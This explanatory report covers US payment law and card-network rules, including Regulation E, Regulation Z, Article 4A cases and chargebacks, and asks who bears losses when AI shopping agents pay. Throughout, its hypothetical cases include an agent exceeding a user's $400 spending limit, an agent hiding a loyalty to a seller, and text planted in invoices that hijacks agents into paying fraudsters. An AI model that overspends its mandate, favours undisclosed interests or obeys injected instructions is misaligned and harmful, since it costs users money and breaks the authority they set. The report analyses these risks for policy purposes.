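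A user might instead argue that the agent provider has a bank's duties. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a "financial institution" includes any firm that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers, even if it doesn't hold her account. The Oklahoma Bankers Association (2022) described how the CFPB applied this to payment apps, whose access device can be just a login. An agent provider or wallet that works the same way might also owe refunds for unauthorized transfers. That would put the loss on a firm that knows about the $400 limit. But the rule the association describes applies to apps with no agreement with the customer's bank, and the user would still have to show that the transfer was unauthorized.

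### Are credit cards safer for the user?

Regulation Z limits cardholders' liability for unauthorized use to $50, no matter how late they report it, and the U.S. Code puts the burden of proof on the card issuer. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* calls these limits "much more expansive" than those of Regulation E. Card networks promise cardholders even more protection.

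However, it can be harder to show that a credit card payment was unauthorized. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a payment is unauthorized only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A person has apparent authority if the cardholder's own conduct leads others to believe she has allowed the payment. An airline that receives a valid card from an agent can't see the $400 limit, so the agent may have apparent authority to spend $900. As in its comment on Regulation E, the CFPB says that if a relative or co-worker overspends, the cardholder is liable until she notifies the issuer.

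A cardholder can create apparent authority after the fact. In *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc*, an accounting manager had herself added to her employer's card account without permission, charged more than $133,000 of personal purchases, and paid the bills with company checks. A federal appeals court held that the company gave her apparent authority by repeatedly paying the bills after receiving notice of the charges, which led American Express to believe she had permission. It found that failing to read ten monthly statements was not enough, though another appeals court had ruled in a similar case that it was.

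A user who keeps paying for her agent's excessive purchases could similarly lose the right to dispute later ones. The court distinguished cardholders whose banks pay the bill automatically each month, because those cardholders may not have seen the charges. Many people who use agents may be in that position.

Credit cards have another advantage, which doesn't depend on who authorized the payment. Goodwin explains that a cardholder can dispute a purchase that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin imagines an agent booking a flight that meets every instruction but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. The passenger could argue that she obviously wanted a ticket she could use. Some customers will also use this right when they just dislike what the agent bought. If the claim holds up, the issuer refunds the customer, and in practice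 the merchant bears the loss.

### Who pays in Cases A to D?

| Case | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card | How settled is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the agent buys a $900 seat despite the $400 limit | Probably the user, for the full $900 | Probably the user, unless she can dispute the purchase itself, in which case the merchant usually pays | No court has decided |
| B: planted text makes the agent pay a fraudster | The user or the bank, depending on who initiated the payment | More likely the issuer or merchant than with a debit card | No court has decided |
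| C: a thief steals credentials the agent holds and spends the money | The bank, apart from the user's $50 or $500 if she reports in time | The issuer or merchant, apart from at most $50 | Mostly settled |
| D: a fake shop deceives the agent | The user if the agent sent a bank transfer; unclear for a debit card | The merchant's side, because the ticket never arrived | Settled for transfers and credit cards, less so for debit cards |

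In Case A, the bank can also argue under both laws that the user received a benefit, because she has a seat on a flight to Denver. If she did, the payment isn't unauthorized, whoever made it. Lande expects this to be an issue for consumers. He also notes that banks must correct an "incorrect" transfer as well as an unauthorized one, but that probably won't help her, because the bank paid the amount it was asked to pay.

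Case B may depend on a few words in the CFPB's comments on fraud. The debit card comment covers someone who "obtained the access device" by fraud. A fraudster who uses prompt injection may never see the card number, since he only needs the agent to use it. The credit card comment also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which describes him much better. A debit card user could still argue that the fraudster made the payment through the agent. Her bank would reply that the agent provider made it, using a card she had supplied.

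The result in Case C is clearer because the user never gave the thief anything. With a credit card, she may not owe even the $50, since the CFPB says a cardholder owes nothing when someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on the card. The bank might dispute this if the thief worked for the agent provider, because the user did give the provider her card.

In Case D, the agent has authority to buy a ticket for $360 and does so, but the seller is a fraud. If the agent pays by bank transfer, the user has still authorized the payment. Rust (2026) calls the Act's protection for scam victims "at best thin" in *Statement for the Record*, a Consumer Federation of America submission. A debit card payment is harder to classify, because a fake shop that collects a card number has arguably obtained an access device by fraud.

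### What does the bank gain by watching?

According to a legal scholar quoted by the court in *DBI Architects*, Congress made card issuers bear most fraud losses because this "stimulates more efficient precautions against losses". The exclusion for furnished cards removes that incentive where it applies, because the bank's share of the loss (s in the previous section's formula) is then zero. The bank might still monitor agents to keep its customers, but it loses nothing directly if it fails to notice an agent overspending.

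A bank may lose nothing even if it notices an agent's unwanted payment. When a thief uses a card, the customer's liability under the $50 limit stops growing once the bank becomes aware of circumstances that suggest fraud, whether or not she has called. When the user has given the agent her card, the Act mentions only notice from the consumer. Read literally, this means a bank could let a payment through at the user's expense even after its fraud model flags the agent for buying nine flights in a day.

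To rely on the exclusion, the bank has to prove that the user gave her card to an agent. Without that proof, a purchase by an overspending agent may look just like theft. The bank therefore has some reason to learn which payments come from agents and how those agents got their credentials. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) observes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. The bank has much less reason to learn about the $400 limit, because once it has proved that the user supplied the card, she pays whether or not the agent obeyed her.

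Better protection for credit card users doesn't necessarily give issuers a stronger incentive to police agents. If the merchant bears the loss in a dispute over quality or delivery, the issuer may save little by preventing that loss.

The user can also try to recover her money from the agent provider, and Goodwin thinks the real legal risk lies here. She may have claims in contract, negligence or product liability. But the bankers, lawyers and consumer advocates at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that many consumers would bring such claims over small sums. Lawsuits are expensive, and most online providers use arbitration clauses that keep customers from suing as a group. Even the law of agency may not apply, since it traditionally covers agents who are people and can owe duties of loyalty and care. If the provider expects few claims, it too can expect to bear only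 a small share of the losses.

### Does it matter who has to prove what happened?

The best-known evidence that the burden of proof changes banks' behavior comes from cash machines. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the computer scientist Ross Anderson compared how American and British banks treated customers who denied making a withdrawal. He saw *Judd v. Citibank*, a 1980 New York case, as the turning point in the United States. Dorothy Judd denied making several withdrawals that Citibank insisted she had made. The judge refused to accept that the bank's systems were infallible, because that would have left customers with "an unmeetable burden of proof". Congress had already put the burden on banks in the 1978 Act, so the case was probably only part of the reason American banks paid more readily than British ones.

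British banks generally insisted that their systems didn't make mistakes. Anderson reports that the minister responsible for banking at first gave the error rate as one in 1.5 million transactions. The official figure rose in stages to one in 34,000 under pressure from customers' lawyers. Anderson calculated that even that rate would mean about 30,000 wrong withdrawals a year in Britain.

British bankers said they would face an avalanche of false claims if they refunded everyone who complained. American banks had to refund customers unless they could prove a claim was false, yet American bankers estimated their losses from dishonest claims at only about $15,000 a year per bank. In high-risk cities such as New York and Los Angeles, the banks used cameras at cash machines to settle disputes.

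Anderson also found that American banks spent less on security hardware. British banks used tamper-resistant devices to protect PINs, while most American banks encrypted them in ordinary software. He concluded that the British banks bought the devices largely to show diligence in disputes with customers. If he was right, the burden of proof affects what kind of security banks buy as well as how much. Banks that mainly need to prove that a user connected an agent may likewise keep good records of the connection but do little to check what the agent buys.

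The comparison can't show how much fraud the American rule prevented. The $15,000 figure covers customers' false claims, not theft from their accounts, and Anderson had no matched fraud rates for the two countries. The countries also differed in their banks, machines and crime. Many of his British examples came from customers' lawsuits, which wouldn't include frauds that no one contested.

Anderson stated the conclusion more strongly in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), writing that American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. But he cited the 1993 survey for this, so the essay adds no independent evidence. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer, Anderson and Bond, 2010) later showed that a thief could use a stolen British card without knowing the PIN while the terminal recorded a correct PIN. This supports Anderson's concern about trusting a bank's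 own records but doesn't measure the effect of the burden of proof. American issuers had weak checks on online purchases, where merchants bore most of the losses, which suggests that the rule works only if the bank can't pass the loss on.

### Who wants the rules to change?

The Consumer Bankers Association says in a paper that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, which could be costly. But it thinks immediate changes to the law are unlikely and may be unnecessary, and it suggests private network rules that would bind agent developers and merchants as well as banks. When the paper was released, the association's president, Lindsey Johnson, said that protections should evolve alongside the technology, "not years after problems emerge". Banks have an interest in this approach because the current exclusion favors them and private rules could move some of the remaining losses to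 agent providers.

Consumer groups want Congress to amend the Act, but their main proposals are about scams, not agents. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) proposes protecting consumers who are defrauded into sending a transfer themselves. In a fuller brief, *Strategies to Prevent Payment Fraud* (2025), it also asks regulators to look more closely at the institutions that receive fraudulent payments. These changes could help in Case D, and perhaps in Case B, but not in Case A, where there is no fraudster.

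State enforcers may press agent providers harder. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. The attorney was speaking at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. That approach would put the cost on the firm best able to enforce the $400 limit, but it was one official's opinion and not a rule.

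The CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, have not settled who pays for an agent's unwanted payment. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on consumer payments by AI agents as of January 2026 and had shown no sign of planning any soon. The association also interprets the Trump administration's position as a signal to let AI agents flourish.

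The agencies' general powers still apply. In 2023, the CFPB, the FTC and two other agencies said using automated systems could violate existing law. People at the association's symposium thought an agent provider could be liable for deception if it claimed to act for the user while hiding its loyalty to a seller. On that view, regulators could act against the provider whose agent chose the $450 offer over the $425 one because of an undisclosed deal.

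## Do the rules for business wires reward a bank for not looking?

The federal protections for consumers' bank transfers don't cover companies. When a company's wire goes wrong, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute, determines who bears the loss. Goodwin notes that all 50 states have adopted Article 4A in nearly the same form. It also covers companies' ACH payments. Whether the bank that sends the money bears the loss depends mainly on the quality of its security checks. The liability of the bank that receives the money can depend on what its staff knew, which gives that bank a financial reason to know less.

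### When does a company's bank have to refund a payment?

Under section 4A-202, a company must cover any payment order that it authorized or that agency law treats as its own.

It may also have to cover an order it never authorized. Most companies agree with their bank on a security procedure, a way of checking that an order really comes from the company, such as a password followed by a one-time code. The company then bears the loss from a fraudulent order if three conditions hold:

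- The procedure was a commercially reasonable way to guard against unauthorized orders.
- The bank followed it, along with any written limits the company had placed on its payments.
- The bank accepted the order in good faith, meaning honestly and in line with reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing.

The bank has to prove the second and third conditions. A judge decides the first by considering what the company asked for, what payments the bank knew the company usually made, what other procedures the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The procedure doesn't have to be the best available.

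Banks try to settle these questions in advance by contract. Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2024), the customer accepts that signing on with the right credentials is a commercially reasonable procedure. Citibank treats any request made that way as authorized, no matter who is using the account. A judge would still have to apply the statutory test.

Banks also have a safer option under the statute. If a company refuses a reasonable procedure that its bank offers, chooses another and agrees in writing to be bound by orders that pass it, the law treats the chosen procedure as reasonable.

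Section 4A-203 gives the company one more defense. As Gillette and Walt explain, the company owes nothing if it proves that the order didn't come from someone it had entrusted with payments or someone who got into its systems. The defense also fails if the thief got the information he needed from a source the company controlled, even if it did nothing wrong. The bank would therefore bear the loss if a thief broke into the bank's own computers, but not if he infected the company's laptop.

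If the company doesn't have to cover the order, section 4A-204 requires the bank to refund the payment with interest. A company that is slow to report the fraud can lose the interest, but it generally has a year to claim the principal.

The bank's share of the loss, s in the earlier formula, is therefore usually either 0 or 1. Making its procedure reasonable can save the bank the whole loss, but further monitoring saves it nothing. How closely the bank watches depends heavily on what courts consider reasonable.

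### How closely do courts expect the bank to watch?

In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used a Maine builder's online credentials to send six batches of ACH payments in seven days, totaling $588,851. The bank blocked or recovered some of the money, but Patco still lost about $345,000. Patco had used the service mainly for its weekly payroll and had never sent more than about $37,000 at once. The first fraudulent batch was for $56,594, came from an unfamiliar computer and went to people Patco had never paid.

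The bank's software gave that batch a risk score of 790 out of 1,000, while Patco's earlier payments had never scored above 214. No one at the bank was reviewing the scores, and the payment went through because the thieves could answer Patco's security questions. The bank had set those questions to appear for every payment over $1, which gave any malware on Patco's computers many chances to record the answers. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these failures together made the procedure commercially unreasonable. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider whether Patco had failed in any of its own duties.

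Two years later, in *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the Eighth Circuit ruled for the bank. A thief had used malware to send $440,000 from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri title company, to a bank in Cyprus. BancorpSouth had offered passwords, software that recognized the customer's computer, daily limits and dual control, which requires a second employee to approve each wire. Choice had set no daily limits and had twice turned down dual control. A few months before the theft, it had asked whether the bank could block foreign wires. The bank said it couldn't and again recommended dual control.

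The court held that dual control was reasonable for Choice, despite the company's argument that it had too few staff. Because Choice had refused dual control in writing, it bore the loss. Choice also argued that the bank should have reviewed the wire for anything unusual, but the court didn't require this. In the court's view, good faith meant carrying out the agreed procedure as both sides could reasonably expect, and neither had expected a clerk to judge whether each wire made sense.

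Not looking for fraud doesn't necessarily protect a bank, because a judge also considers what similar banks do. The bank in *Patco* lost after detecting the fraud and ignoring its own fraud scores, but it might still have lost with its scoring switched off. In *Choice Escrow*, BancorpSouth won without checking whether the wire fitted its customer's habits, but the lesson for banks is to offer a strong check and get any refusal in writing.

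### What happens when nobody reads the warnings?

Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, had bought steel from Olympic Steel for more than nine years. In October 2018, fraudsters who had hacked Studco's email posed as Olympic and sent new bank details. Studco then made four ACH payments, totaling $558,868.71, to the account number in those details. The account was at 1st Advantage, a Virginia credit union, and belonged to Lesa Taylor, who apparently believed she was handling the money for a real estate job.

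For each deposit, the credit union's software recorded a warning that the name on the payment didn't match Taylor's. The software produced hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day, but it alerted no one, and staff didn't routinely read them. The credit union learned of the fraud only when Studco's president contacted it on November 21. Studco never got its money back and had to pay Olympic again.

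Section 4A-207 covers payments in which the name and account number belong to different people. The payee's bank may rely on the number unless it knows about the conflict, and it has no duty to check. In *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, the trial judge ruled for Studco, finding that reasonable routines would have alerted the credit union after the first payment. The Fourth Circuit reversed in 2025, in an opinion by Judge Niemeyer. It held that under the statute an individual at the bank must actually know about the conflict, and that stored warnings no one had read didn't amount to knowledge.

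Judge Wynn agreed with this reading of the law but thought there was some evidence that the credit union knew about the mismatch. On October 25, Taylor tried to send two overseas wires that triggered a federal sanctions alert. The compliance manager opened an investigation and looked at the account's history, but kept no record of what he did. Two more Studco payments, together worth more than $150,000, arrived in November. Wynn thought a court could infer that someone had seen the mismatch by then, since a glance at the stored reports would have revealed it. He still ruled for the credit union because, in his view, Studco could claim only from its own bank, JPMorgan Chase, which could then claim from the credit union.

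Wynn's argument shows how investigating an alert can expose a bank to liability. If the credit union had ignored the sanctions alert, there would have been no investigation from which to infer knowledge. The law firm Katten titled its alert on the case *The More You Know Can Hurt You*. A bank could also conclude that it is safer to keep few notes, though nothing in the opinions suggests that 1st Advantage kept few notes for that reason.

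Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank receives 250,000 mismatched deposits a year and that 50 of them are frauds of $140,000 each, about the average of Studco's four payments. If no one reads the warnings, the victims lose $7 million and the bank loses nothing. If the bank pays staff $2 per warning to read them all, it spends $500,000, and the staff stop 40 of the frauds but let ten through.

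If courts decide the bank knew about those ten mismatches, it owes $1.4 million. Reading the warnings would then have cut the total cost to everyone from $7 million to $1.9 million but raised the bank's own cost from zero to $1.9 million. The bank would owe less if some employees had honestly concluded that both names belonged to the same business. Even then, it would have spent $500,000 to prevent losses it didn't have to bear.

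Automated checks may carry less legal risk than human ones, because software could return every deposit whose named recipient is completely different from the account holder without any employee learning of the mismatch. If a bank had an AI model read the warnings, a court would have to decide whether the model's findings counted as the bank's knowledge.

### Why have such a rule at all?

One argument for the rule is that requiring someone to examine every mismatch would slow payments and make them more expensive. Niemeyer points out that ACH handles more than 33 billion transfers a year, worth over $86 trillion. Many mismatches are harmless, such as a missing middle initial or "Jr." Clear rules also let banks and companies predict their risks, insure against them and set prices. Finality matters too, because a bank that has passed money on needs to know that a stranger further back in the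 chain won't demand it later.

Studco was also well placed to prevent the fraud. The emails came from Olysteel.net, but Olympic used Olysteel.com. They also asked Studco to send its payments for Olympic, an Ohio steel company, to a local credit union in Virginia. A phone call to Olympic would probably have prevented the fraud. The lawyer Nadine Dorsht writes in *Deposit Contracts Do Heavy Lifting As Fraud Moves Upstream* that courts increasingly see parties further up the payment chain as best placed to spot red flags.

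Those points are good reasons for Studco to bear much of the loss, but weaker reasons for the credit union to bear none. When the second payment arrived, the credit union already had a record of the first mismatch. Software can also tell a missing initial from an entirely different name, so a duty to act on serious mismatches wouldn't require staff to read thousands of warnings a day.

Even a small share of the loss could change the bank's decision. If the bank in the example had to bear 10% of these losses whether or not it knew about the mismatch, ignoring the warnings would cost it $700,000. Reading them would cost $500,000 for staff and $140,000 for its share of the losses from frauds the staff missed, so the bank would save $60,000 by reading them.

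Banks have other reasons to monitor accounts. 1st Advantage ran a separate system to detect money laundering and other breaches of its rules, though it raised no alerts about Taylor's account. Shelli Clarkston, in *How Banks Can Better Prepare For Wire Fraud Risks*, advises banks to deal with name and number mismatches to limit their liability. The actual-knowledge rule gives banks less reason to look, but these cases can't show how much it reduces monitoring.

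### What if an AI agent handles a company's payments?

Suppose a company gives an AI agent valid credentials for its bank account and tells it to pay suppliers' invoices of up to $50,000. No court appears to have decided a case like this, so the answer has to come from the ordinary rules of Article 4A.

If the agent exceeds its $50,000 limit and wires $90,000, the company will probably bear the loss. The bank received the right credentials, and section 4A-203 is unlikely to help the company because the company itself gave the agent access. A limit that appears only in the agent's instructions doesn't shift the loss to the bank. But if the company had also given the bank the limit in writing, the bank would have had to comply with it and would probably owe a refund for letting the $90,000 through.

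A hijacked agent is harder for the bank to spot. Say a fraudster hides text in an invoice that makes the agent wire him $45,000. The amount is within the limit and the credentials are valid. A court might find that the agent made the payment with the company's authority. If it found that the fraudster had made an unauthorized payment, he would still have worked through the company's systems, so section 4A-203 would again be little help to the company.

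The company's best argument would be that the security procedure was unreasonable for a customer that pays through an agent, because a correct password doesn't show whose instructions the agent is following. The argument would be stronger if the bank knew about the agent, and stronger still if, as in *Patco*, the bank's software had flagged the payment.

Banks could protect themselves as BancorpSouth did, by offering to have a person approve every wire. A company that bought an agent to avoid that work may well refuse, and a written refusal would put the loss back on the company. A second AI agent as approver might formally satisfy dual control, but the text hidden in the invoice could fool both agents.

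An agent could also fall for an email with false bank details, as Studco's staff did. The payee's bank could again rely on the account number, even if its software had recorded a mismatch.

In most of these situations, Article 4A gives the company a stronger reason than either bank to watch the agent. A large company can test the agent, buy insurance and negotiate with the provider over who pays for the agent's mistakes. But the companies in these three cases were a builder, a title company and a metal fabricator, and smaller businesses like them may struggle to judge whether an agent is secure.

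### Do the same rules apply to consumers' wires?

Courts and regulators have long applied Article 4A to consumers' wires too, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act excludes transfers that banks make over wire networks. New York's attorney general is challenging how far that exclusion goes in a suit against Citibank over money that thieves wired out of consumers' accounts. The state argues that an online wire has two parts, an electronic payment order from the consumer's account and a transfer between banks, and that the Act excludes only the second. Citibank says the whole transaction is one excluded wire.

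Judge Oetken accepted the state's reading in January 2025, at an early stage of *The People of the State of New York v. Citibank, N.A.* The Second Circuit agreed that September to hear Citibank's appeal, according to Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025). At the hearing on April 6, 2026, the judges "seemed responsive" to the bank's arguments, Perera reported in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026). The case was still pending in early May, when Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026) predicted a ruling later in the year. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Other courts disagree on the question, and some in California have sided with the banks.

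If New York wins, banks within the Second Circuit would probably have to treat an unauthorized online wire much like other unauthorized consumer transfers, with deadlines for investigating and temporary refunds in the meantime. That would give banks more reason to stop such wires before the money leaves, but it might also lead them to offer fewer online wires. ABA Banking Journal (2025) summarizes the industry's warning that banks would probably set strict limits, raise fees or stop offering online wires. The warning serves the banks' interests, but it fits the earlier example of a bank that finds it cheaper to block payments than to monitor them.

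Even then, a consumer who gave her AI agent her login might not get her money back, because the exclusion for furnished access devices could apply to wires too.

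## How do card networks split the loss, and what changes when an agent buys?

Card networks settle most disputes themselves, whereas victims of wire fraud may have to sue a bank to find out who bears the loss. The networks apply private rules that banks accept when they join and pass on to merchants by contract. Federal law limits how much of a fraud loss the bank that issued the card can leave with its customer, and the network's rules determine how much of the rest that bank can pass to the merchant or its bank.

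### What happens after a customer complains?

Suppose a user finds a $380 airline charge on her card and tells her issuer that she didn't make it. The issuer typically credits her account while it investigates. To start a chargeback, it picks a reason code, which identifies the type of complaint, and takes the $380 back from the acquirer through the network. The acquirer then takes it from the airline.

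The code matters because it determines what the merchant has to prove. Mastercard has four main codes, according to *MasterCard*, a guide by the payment processor Valitor. Code 4837 covers fraud, 4808 covers problems with the issuer's approval, 4834 covers processing errors, and 4853 covers complaints about the purchase itself. Those complaints include a hotel room that doesn't match its description and, according to Redo's *The Mastercard chargeback reason codes a Shopify store actually sees*, an order that never arrives. Visa has a similar system, in which condition 10.4 covers online fraud and 13.3 covers goods that are defective or not as described.

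*Mastercard transactions*, a guide from the acquirer Elavon, reports that 41% of Mastercard chargebacks in 2024 used fraud code 4837. An issuer has 120 days from the purchase to file a chargeback under that code.

The merchant can accept the chargeback or contest it by sending evidence through its acquirer. To contest a fraud claim, it tries to show that the cardholder or someone she authorized took part in the purchase. For a complaint about quality, it might send the product description, proof of delivery and the terms the customer accepted. If the issuer still disagrees, the two banks have a last chance to settle before the case goes to arbitration. The network is the arbitrator, as Stripe's *Chargeback arbitration* describes for Mastercard.

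Many disputes end earlier because they aren't worth fighting. If contesting a chargeback takes $20 of staff time and the merchant wins half its cases, it should give up on any order worth less than $40, even one where it did nothing wrong. Merchants still can't ignore chargebacks, though. Goodwin notes that those with high chargeback rates risk penalties from their processors and acquirers, or losing their accounts.

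### Why do merchants bear so much online fraud?

Under the card networks' zero-liability promise, cardholders owe nothing for unauthorized payments, not even the $50 that federal law allows. Visa (2024) lists this promise among its rules for issuers, so the issuer has to refund the customer, but that does not settle whether the issuer also bears the loss.

In a shop, the issuer traditionally bore the loss from a fake card if the merchant had followed the rules for accepting it. The issuer had made the card and approved the payment. Online, the merchant never sees a card, and the networks let the issuer charge the payment back unless the merchant has a defense. Visa's *Other Fraud*, a page of advice for merchants, lists several. The merchant can show that it has already refunded the payment, that the cardholder has dropped her complaint, or that the issuer authenticated her during the purchase.

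Without that authentication, merchants used to struggle to prove that the real cardholder had placed the order, according to the *FAQs* of Adyen, another payment processor. The rule makes some sense because a merchant can delay a suspicious shipment or check a delivery address. But the issuer knows the customer's spending history, and the rule gives it little incentive to use that knowledge to protect the merchant.

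### Did the liability shifts reduce fraud?

The networks have twice used a liability shift to get firms to adopt a security measure. In October 2015, they changed who bears the loss from counterfeit cards in US shops. The data on a magnetic stripe never changes, so a thief can copy it onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes copied data nearly useless at a chip terminal. After the shift, a merchant without a chip terminal bore the loss if someone used a magnetic-stripe copy of a chip card. The issuer bore the loss if it had issued the card without a chip, or if both sides had upgraded and a counterfeit still got through.

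Merchants adopted chip readers quickly. Visa counted fewer than 400,000 US locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and more than three million by the end of 2018. It also reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at merchants that had upgraded.

The national figures are much less impressive. Fumiko Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026), a briefing for the Kansas City Fed, separates two kinds of debit network. Dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, approve and settle a payment in two steps, while single-message networks, such as Star and Pulse, do both in one. Between 2015 and 2021, counterfeit fraud fell as a share of in-store spending on single-message networks but not on dual-message ones.

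Visa's figure and Hayashi's can both be right, because criminals could take copied cards to shops that hadn't upgraded. Gas stations were an obvious target, since the networks gave them until April 2021 to put chip readers in their pumps. From 2021 to 2023, counterfeit fraud on dual-message networks finally fell by 90 cents, to $8.00 per $10,000 spent in person. The timing fits the change at the pumps, but Hayashi doesn't test that explanation. On single-message networks, counterfeit fraud rose by 50 cents over the same two years, to $2.20.

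Fraud with lost and stolen cards rose on both kinds of network from 2015 to 2023. Chips did little to prevent it because US networks generally didn't require a PIN with them, so a thief could still use the original card. In 2023, all in-store fraud on dual-message debit networks came to $14.20 per $10,000, compared with $1.00 on cards in Australia and 70 cents in the European Economic Area.

The second liability shift applies to online purchases. Under 3-D Secure, an authentication system the networks share, the merchant sends the issuer details about the order and the shopper's device. The issuer either approves the shopper without her noticing or asks her for more proof, such as a one-time code sent to her phone. If the issuer authenticates her and the purchase turns out fraudulent, it usually bears the loss.

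Merchants can still lose money under this arrangement, because the extra step can drive away customers. Suppose a shop earns $40 on a $200 order and loses the full $200 on one order in 500. Fraud then costs it an average of 40 cents an order. If 3-D Secure eliminated that cost but drove away more than one customer in 100, the shop would lose more from missed sales than it saved on fraud.

European law generally requires strong authentication for online card payments, so merchants there have less choice about using it. In 2023, online card fraud was $10.30 per $10,000 spent in the European Economic Area, $19.20 in Australia, and higher still on both kinds of US debit network. This suggests that authentication helps, although the US figures leave out credit cards and the countries differ in other ways. The comparison isn't good evidence about the effect of the liability shift itself, because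 European merchants had to authenticate their customers whoever bore the loss.

### Who bears debit card fraud now?

The latest official US figures come from the Federal Reserve Board (2025), which surveys large debit card issuers every two years. Total fraud losses were $17.63 per $10,000 spent in 2023, up from $7.80 in 2011, according to Independent Banker's *Fed report* (2025). PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports each party's share of the losses. Multiplying the totals by these shares gives each party's loss.

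| Who bore the loss | Share in 2011 | Share in 2023 | Loss per $10,000 in 2011 | Loss per $10,000 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% | $3.00 | $8.80 |
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% | $4.70 | $5.00 |
| Cardholders | Under 1.8% | 21.8% | About $0.10 | $3.80 |

Debit fraud per dollar spent has more than doubled since 2011, and merchants and cardholders have borne nearly all of the increase. Issuers' share of the losses fell by half, so they lose only slightly more per dollar spent than they did then. On average, an issuer that prevents $1 of debit fraud now saves about 28 cents. The savings on a particular purchase may be very different, because issuers can pass on more of the losses from online fraud.

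The rise in cardholders' losses is surprising because the networks promise zero liability. Some cardholders may lose money because they don't notice a fraudulent charge, and others because the issuer rejects their claim. Hayashi doesn't establish the cause, but she suggests finding out which consumers bear these losses and cites research showing that financially vulnerable people are more likely to bear them.

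It is hard to tell how much of this the chip liability shift caused. The shift probably sped up the purchase of chip terminals, because merchants without one faced a new cost from a known date. The chips themselves made copied cards less useful in upgraded shops and gave criminals a reason to move online, where stolen card numbers still worked. But online debit fraud was already rising as a share of online spending before 2015. Online shopping also grew, which by itself would raise the overall fraud rate and the merchants' share of losses. No group of similar US banks and merchants went without the shift, so there is no comparison group.

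The shift rewarded firms for adopting one measure, and fraud grew in places the measure didn't cover. That could happen again if the networks reward merchants for accepting approved AI agents while other agents keep shopping through ordinary web pages.

### What if the customer is wrong about the fraud?

Some customers report fraud on purchases they made themselves. Visa calls this first-party misuse, and merchants often call it friendly fraud. Some want to keep the goods and get their money back, but others make a mistake. According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, Visa found that 70% of surveyed cardholders who had disputed a charge assume purchases they don't recognize are fraudulent.

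An issuer has little reason to question these claims if the merchant will pay, because doing so risks annoying a good customer and saves the issuer nothing. Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2023) describes a rule meant to correct this imbalance. Since April 2023, a merchant has been able to defeat an online fraud claim with evidence linking the cardholder, or a person she authorized, to the purchase. This evidence can include earlier undisputed purchases from the same device or internet address. Visa says there that false claims are rising but gives no count, and merchants and issuers will often disagree about which claims are false.

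AI agents make this evidence less reliable. An agent that runs in the user's browser may leave the same traces as the user. If planted text leads the agent to pay a fraudster, as in Case B, the records may look as if the user made the purchase herself. An agent that runs in a data center leaves different traces, so the merchant may be unable to link even a genuine order to the customer.

Agents also give dishonest customers a new excuse. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh warns merchants about customers who falsely claim that "my agent went rogue." Suresh leads work on agents at the payment processor Worldpay, now part of Global Payments, which sells tools to detect AI agents, but the concern is reasonable because a merchant usually has no record of what the customer asked the agent to do.

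A customer may also complain in good faith about an item she never chose. If she asked for "good running shoes" and the agent bought a pair she dislikes, she may well tell her bank that she didn't buy them. Neither the fraud code nor the code for faulty goods really fits her complaint.

### Why don't the old authentication rules work for agents?

Card networks divide payments into those the customer starts and those the merchant starts under an earlier agreement, such as a monthly subscription. The law firm FBT Gibbons argues in *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* (2026) that an agent's purchase fits neither group. The customer isn't there when the agent pays, and she often has no earlier agreement with the merchant because the agent chose it.

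3-D Secure has the same problem. Issuers look at as many as 150 pieces of data, including typing speed and location, to decide whether a shopper is real. An agent in a data center doesn't type like a person, so the issuer is likely to ask for more proof. The agent can't receive a text message or supply a fingerprint, so the purchase fails. If the merchant completes the sale without 3-D Secure, it normally remains liable for fraud.

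Card networks give each approved agent a token, a substitute card number that works only under set conditions. Suresh says that if an agent authenticates properly and uses a valid token, the issuer generally bears the fraud loss under existing token rules. The customer can still dispute the charge. The networks haven't created a separate liability shift for agents, but the result for fraud is similar to that under 3-D Secure.

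This gives merchants a reason to prefer approved agents and issuers a reason to be careful about which agents get tokens. It does much less to stop an agent from exceeding its mandate, because the issuer can't see the user's $400 limit from a valid token unless someone builds the limit into it.

EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, is working on services that would let firms record what a consumer authorized and look it up before, during and after a payment (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). It may also add a signal showing that an agent took part. These technical proposals don't determine who bears the loss when a purchase doesn't match the record.

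### What does Visa require of agent providers?

Visa has gone furthest in writing agents into its rulebook. Since April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons, its core rules have required identity checks and the use of Visa's tokens for agent purchases. Goodwin lists the other main duties of an agent provider, which must:

- register with the network;
- verify and authenticate the user's instruction;
- enforce spending controls that match the authority the user gave;
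- keep records of the authorization and the details of each purchase.

TinyFish reports that the provider has to keep order confirmations for 120 days. A confirmation can prove that the agent bought a $900 seat, but it may not show why the agent ignored the $400 limit.

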